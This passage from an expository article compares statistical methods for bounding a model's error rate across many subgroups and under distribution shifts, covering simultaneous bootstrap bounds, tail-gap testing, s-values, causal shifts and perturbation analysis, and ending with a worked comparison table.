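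3. Record the largest scaled difference over all the groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of the recorded maxima don't exceed.

For a group with share p of the data, the margin around its observed average loss is then

t · s · max(p, p₀)^(3/2)/p²

Here s is the standard deviation of the loss over the whole test set, and p₀ is a size threshold, which Cherian and Candès set at 1%. Because t allows for the largest deviation on the list, the evaluator can choose which group to report after seeing all the results. That removes the selection effect that makes the worst of many groups look worse than it is.

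Above the threshold, the margin is t·s/√p, so it shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary interval. Below the threshold, the margin grows much faster as groups get smaller, so a group with a share of 0.5% gets four times the margin of a group with 1%, instead of 1.4 times. Without this extra width, the erratic averages of a few tiny groups would determine t, and the bootstrap would fail. An earlier version in the same paper used a margin proportional to 1/p² for groups of every size, and its limits were useless for all but the largest groups.

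One of their examples has 4,000 simulated cases and a single covariate that runs from 0 to 5. For each case, a model predicts a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time on average. The groups are the 1,275 intervals of the covariate with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, the predicted range contains the outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

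The other main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Cherian and Candès examined 6,781 defendants in groups defined by race, sex, age and their combinations (58 groups according to a figure caption, 48 according to the text). They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and these included nearly every group of defendants under 25.

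The flags have a weaker guarantee than the limits above. Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate at 10%, so on average at most 10% of the flags are wrong. They consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. The guarantee does not cover groups without a flag, so a missing flag is not evidence that the tool treats a group well.

An evaluator who fixes a group in advance doesn't need an error model, because the group's observed average loss is an unbiased estimate of its true average loss, however complicated the relation between the attributes and the loss. The estimate can be wrong only because of sampling error, which the bootstrap measures.

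But the deviations have to shrink for all the groups together as the sample grows, so the theorem requires the collection to have a finite VC dimension, which limits how intricate it can be. Intervals, boxes and half-spaces meet this condition even when there are infinitely many of them, but the collection of all possible subgroups does not. If an attribute is continuous, one of those subgroups contains exactly the test cases the model got wrong, and its observed error rate is 100% at any sample size. W_α is a maximum over that unlimited collection, so its estimators need the error model in place of a limit on the groups.

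Cherian and Candès also tested coverage, which the studies of the tail-average method did not. In 200 simulated datasets per setting, their scaled 90% limits all held at once in 81% to 87% of datasets with 100 or 200 cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600 cases. The standard error of these figures is about 2 percentage points.

They also object to worst-case evaluation in general, because the worst shift in a mathematically convenient set is unlikely to resemble a real one. Their bounds extend to smooth reweightings of the population, so an evaluator can bound performance under a particular shift, and the bounds hold for infinitely many such shifts. However, the evaluator has to know which shift to check, and W_α is meant for cases where the relevant shift is unknown.

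### Testing for gaps across very many groups

There can be far more combinations of attributes than test examples. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) addresses the simpler question of whether performance is equal across these groups or there is a gap of at least ε. A group's gap is the absolute difference between its average loss and the overall average.

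Testing for the largest gap requires on the order of |G|/ε² cases, where |G| is the number of groups. The paper proves that no test on random samples can do better when the groups are equally common. It therefore replaces the largest gap with the tail gap, which is the average gap over the worst fraction α of the population (the paper writes this fraction as 1−α).

The test estimates S, the average squared gap over the whole population, rather than the gap of any single group. The worst fraction α of the population contributes at least α times the squared tail gap, so S is at least αε² if the tail gap is at least ε. If there are no gaps, S is zero. The test reports a gap when its estimate of S is at least αε²/2.

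To estimate S, the evaluator needs the average across groups of the squared mean loss. Two cases from the same group are enough to contribute to this estimate, because the expected product of their losses is the group's squared mean loss. With 10,000 cases spread over a million equally common groups, nearly every group is empty, but about 50 pairs of cases share a group. The number of pairs is proportional to n²/|G|, so the number of cases needed grows with √|G| instead of |G|. For 20 yes/no attributes, |G| is about a million and √|G| is about a thousand.

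The full bound on the number of cases is less generous. It is of order

√|G|/(αε²) + |G|^(1/3)/(α²ε⁴)

With α and ε both at 0.1, and ignoring the unknown constants, this bound is below |G|/ε² only when there are more than about a million groups. If the evaluator can choose whom to test, they can pick groups at random and test two people from each. The number of people this design needs doesn't depend on the number of groups, and its bound is of order 1/(α²ε⁴), which is a million with the same values. The bounds may be pessimistic, though. In a simulation with 1,024 equally common groups, a fifth of which had a rate of 5% instead of 50%, this design detected the difference almost perfectly with 100 cases.

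Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate how many groups an evaluator could handle with 50,000 cases and the same α and ε. Above 2^17.6 groups, or about 200,000, every test for the largest gap is wrong at least 45% of the time, which is hardly better than random guessing. For the tail gap, the corresponding limit is 2^25.2, or about 39 million. Both limits come from lower bounds on the error probability. Their proof therefore does not rule out testing the tail gap with up to 39 million groups, but the test they propose may work only with far fewer.

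The saving comes from ignoring gaps that affect few people, so the test can overlook rare groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and has a gap of 0.5, and nobody else has any gap, the tail gap at α = 10% is only 0.005. The test also doesn't identify the group responsible for a gap, and it counts gaps where the model serves a group unusually well. The theory covers only losses of 0 or 1.

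### Small intersectional groups

An older approach, by Kearns and others, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share before comparing it with a tolerance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with a share below 1% has no protection, since even a gap of 1 passes. The rule also discourages data collection. A group that makes up 1% of the data and has a gap of 0.70 gets a weighted gap of 0.007. If collecting more data raises the group's share to 2%, the weighted gap doubles to 0.014 and the model may fail.

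One proposal is to set a minimum performance for every group and decide who has the burden of proof. An "optimist" accepts the model unless some group's performance is significantly below the minimum. A "pessimist" accepts it only if every group's performance is significantly above the minimum. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 70% and a group has 50 people. Under the proposed formula, the optimist accepts the model for this group if it gets at least 30 people right, and the pessimist requires at least 40.

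Their formula ignores the number of groups tested. The optimist has to correct for that number, since one of many groups may fail by chance, but the pessimist doesn't, because a model with one truly bad group can pass only if that group passes, which happens at most about 5% of the time. Under the pessimist's approach, though, a single group with too few cases prevents certification.

The *meval* toolbox is closer to everyday practice. The user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. For error rates, the toolbox uses Wilson intervals, which work well when errors are rare. If a model makes no errors in 20 cases, for example, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%. The toolbox also uses random permutations to test whether groups differ, and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.

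To limit the number of tests, *meval* compares each group only with its complementary group, which differs on every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, and leaves out younger men and older women. This can miss differences that appear only when attributes are combined. In the first section's example with age and region, each group has the same error rate as its complement, so none of these tests would find the fivefold difference, and the evaluator would have to notice it in the intervals.

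Its case studies also show that differences between subgroups can depend on the choice of metric. The accuracy of a model that classifies skin lesions differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some than in others. How well the model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones did not differ significantly. Differences in how common a condition is can also affect W_α when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

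Other methods estimate performance on small groups more precisely by borrowing strength, which means using data from similar groups. The simplest version pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. Suppose true error rates vary between groups around 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a group has 4 errors in 10 cases. With so few cases, the best weighted average of the group's 40% and the overall 10% gives the 40% a weight of only 22%, for an estimate of about 16.5%. Estimates made this way are more accurate on average over many groups, but this one is far too low if the group's true rate is 40%.

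The synthetic test cases in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* borrow strength too, because the generator learns from all the groups. To get an interval, the researchers train several generators independently and use the spread of their estimates. They report better coverage than existing approaches. But all the generators learn from the same test set, so the spread may not reflect how the estimate would change with a new sample. The error model behind W_α also borrows strength, but its correction term at least compares the predictions with observed losses in the selected group.

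### The smallest shift that overturns a finding

W_α fixes the size of the shift and asks how bad the loss can get. The certificate size α* reverses the question, and so does the s-value of Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*. They ask how small a change in the population could overturn a statistical finding, such as the sign of a regression coefficient. They measure the change from the present population P to a new one Q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P), the average logarithm of the reweighting factor among people in Q. The s-value is

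s = max of exp(−D(Q‖P)) over all Q in which the finding no longer holds

It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. Based on their experience, they suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability.

For an average, the search over populations reduces to a search for one number. If the finding is that the average loss is below a critical level c, then

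s = min over λ of E[exp(λ(L − c))]

The earlier population of four groups has an average loss of 0.105, so with c = 0.20 and losses of 0 or 1, s = 0.96. The model looks extremely unstable because the shift can act on the outcomes directly and make errors more common. The same problem arises when Z contains the true outcome.

In the directional version, only chosen variables can shift, and the distribution of everything else given those variables stays fixed. If the chosen variables are the attributes Z, the conditional loss μ(Z) replaces L in the formula. The s-value then falls to 0.68, but the evaluator again needs an error model to estimate μ.

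In the shift that gives an s-value of 0.68, group D grows sixfold, from 5% to 30% of the population, and group A shrinks from 50% to 26%. The certificate size for the same critical loss is 30%, which allows no group to become more than 3.3 times as common. The s-value can therefore represent a large increase in one rare group combined with moderate changes elsewhere, whereas a cap on the reweighting factor would have to be raised for every group to allow the same shift. The s-value is never smaller than the certificate size, because any subgroup with share α has an exp(−D) of at least α.

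The s-value also applies to quantities that are not averages. Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same fitted slope (0.5) and p-value (0.002). When only the covariate can shift, the s-value of the slope is 0.63 for the dataset whose points follow a curve, because a line fitted to another part of the curve can slope the other way. It is 0 for the other three.

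### Shifts with a stated cause

Thams and colleagues object to worst-case subpopulations because such subpopulations may correspond to absurd policies. In their method, the evaluator chooses which mechanisms can change, such as how doctors decide to order a laboratory test, and by how much. If a yes/no variable has probability p of being "yes", the shift adds a number δ to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

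In their example, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the log-odds of testing can change by at most 1 for each group, the testing rate can rise to 50% for healthy patients and fall to 50% for sick ones. These limits rule out the hospital described earlier, which tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

These shifts also reweight the existing data, but with a separate limit for each mechanism. If doctors order a test for 1% of patients, adding 3 to the log-odds raises this to 17%. To allow that change with a single cap on reweighting, the evaluator would need an α of about 6%, which would also let any other kind of patient become 17 times as common.

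Finding the worst δ by reweighting the data is slow and unreliable, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ. Its coefficients are covariances between the loss and the shifting variables, which the evaluator can estimate from the original data. They tested this on artificial images of faces, using a gender classifier and 31 adjustable shifts in attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% before any shift. The quadratic method found shifts that lowered it to 87.4% on average, compared with a predicted 86.3%. Direct reweighting found weaker shifts, which lowered it to 88.9%, compared with a predicted 82.1%. That prediction was too low because the search selected a noisy estimate that was low partly by chance.

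An evaluator can see which changes make up the worst shift. In one run, the largest change raised the proportion of bald people among older women from 5% to 11%. However, the quadratic approximation is accurate only for small shifts. The evaluator also has to observe the variables that change, and if they leave out an important mechanism, the estimated worst case will be too optimistic.

### Shifts that move the data points

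Reweighting cannot produce a kind of person who is absent from the data. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also allow the data points to change. They look for the smallest perturbation that raises the average loss to a chosen level by moving cases, reweighting them, or both. The perturbation's size grows by θ₁ times a case's weight times the squared distance when the case is moved, and by θ₂ times a penalty, such as the one in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, when its weight is increased. If θ₁ is infinite, cases can only be reweighted, and the measure reduces to one like the s-value. If θ₂ is infinite, cases can only be moved.

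This can represent measurement errors, deliberate manipulation of the inputs and combinations of inputs that nobody in the sample has. For a loss of 0 or 1, the penalty for moving a case depends on its distance from the nearest input that the model would get wrong. A model with many cases close to its decision boundary can therefore score badly even if it made no errors in the test data, and W_α would not reflect this.

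Blanchet and colleagues compared neural networks trained in different ways to predict income. Training against altered inputs produced the most stable network when movement was lightly penalised, and training that emphasised cases with high losses did so when reweighting was lightly penalised. A model's ranking thus depends on the penalties θ₁ and θ₂, whose right values cannot be determined from the data.

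They also let one input move at a time to find the inputs to which a model is most sensitive. For income prediction in California, these included an indicator for being American Indian. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. However, their theory treats inputs as continuous, so the indicator can move to a value between 0 and 1, which no real person has.

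A moved case also keeps its original outcome. This is reasonable if the move represents a misread thermometer, since the patient's illness doesn't depend on the reading, but much less reasonable if it represents a patient who is 20 years older. The evaluator also needs access to the model to get its predictions for the altered inputs. Generating synthetic test cases requires this too, but the other methods need only the recorded losses or predictions.

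### One problem, several answers

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 test cases with four yes/no attributes: whether the patient is over 65, is a woman, lives in the north, and had a laboratory test. Each of the 16 combinations has the error rate of one of the four groups above. Half of the patients are in combinations with an error rate of 5%, 30% are in combinations with 10%, and 15% are in three combinations of 500 patients each with 20%. The last 5%, women over 65 in the north who had the test, have an error rate of 40%. The evaluator considers an error rate of 20% acceptable. For simplicity, the observed error rates equal the true ones.

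| Approach | What the evaluator would get | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Tail average, α = 10% | 30%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 33% | How high is the error rate in the worst tenth of patients? |
| Bounds for listed groups | A limit for each of the 80 groups that the attributes define singly or combined; at most about 47% for the worst | Which of these groups are acceptable? |
| Tail-gap test, ε = 0.1 | "Gap present" (S is 0.0072, against a cut-off of 0.0005) | Is performance unequal at all? |
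| *meval* | 40% for the worst group, with an interval from 36% to 44%, and a test against its complement | How does each group compare, taken separately? |
| s-value for attribute shifts | 0.68 | How small a change in the patient mix would raise the error rate to 20%? |
| Parametric shift | A worst-case error rate and the change in test ordering that causes it | What if doctors ordered tests differently for the same patients? |
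| Moving data points | The cheapest mix of altered inputs and weights that raises the error rate to 20% | How much corruption and shift together can the model withstand? |

The 47% comes from a simple Bonferroni correction. The bootstrap should give a somewhat lower limit, because the groups overlap.

With only 16 combinations, the evaluator can also put an upper limit on the tail average without an error model. Any subgroup is a mixture of the combinations, so its error rate can't exceed the average of their upper limits, weighted by their shares of the subgroup. Upper limits that hold for all 16 combinations at once with 95% confidence are about 46% for the worst combination and 25% for the next three, so the worst tenth has an error rate of at most about 35%. (This ignores a small uncertainty about the shares.) That limit is about three percentage points higher than the corresponding one-sided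 limit of 32% from the tail-average method, which uses the error model.

This doesn't work if the attributes include exact age or hundreds of postcodes, because most combinations would have only a few cases and their upper limits would be close to 100%. The evaluator would have to use a coarser list, which might split the worst group across several larger ones, or an error model, which might not find it.
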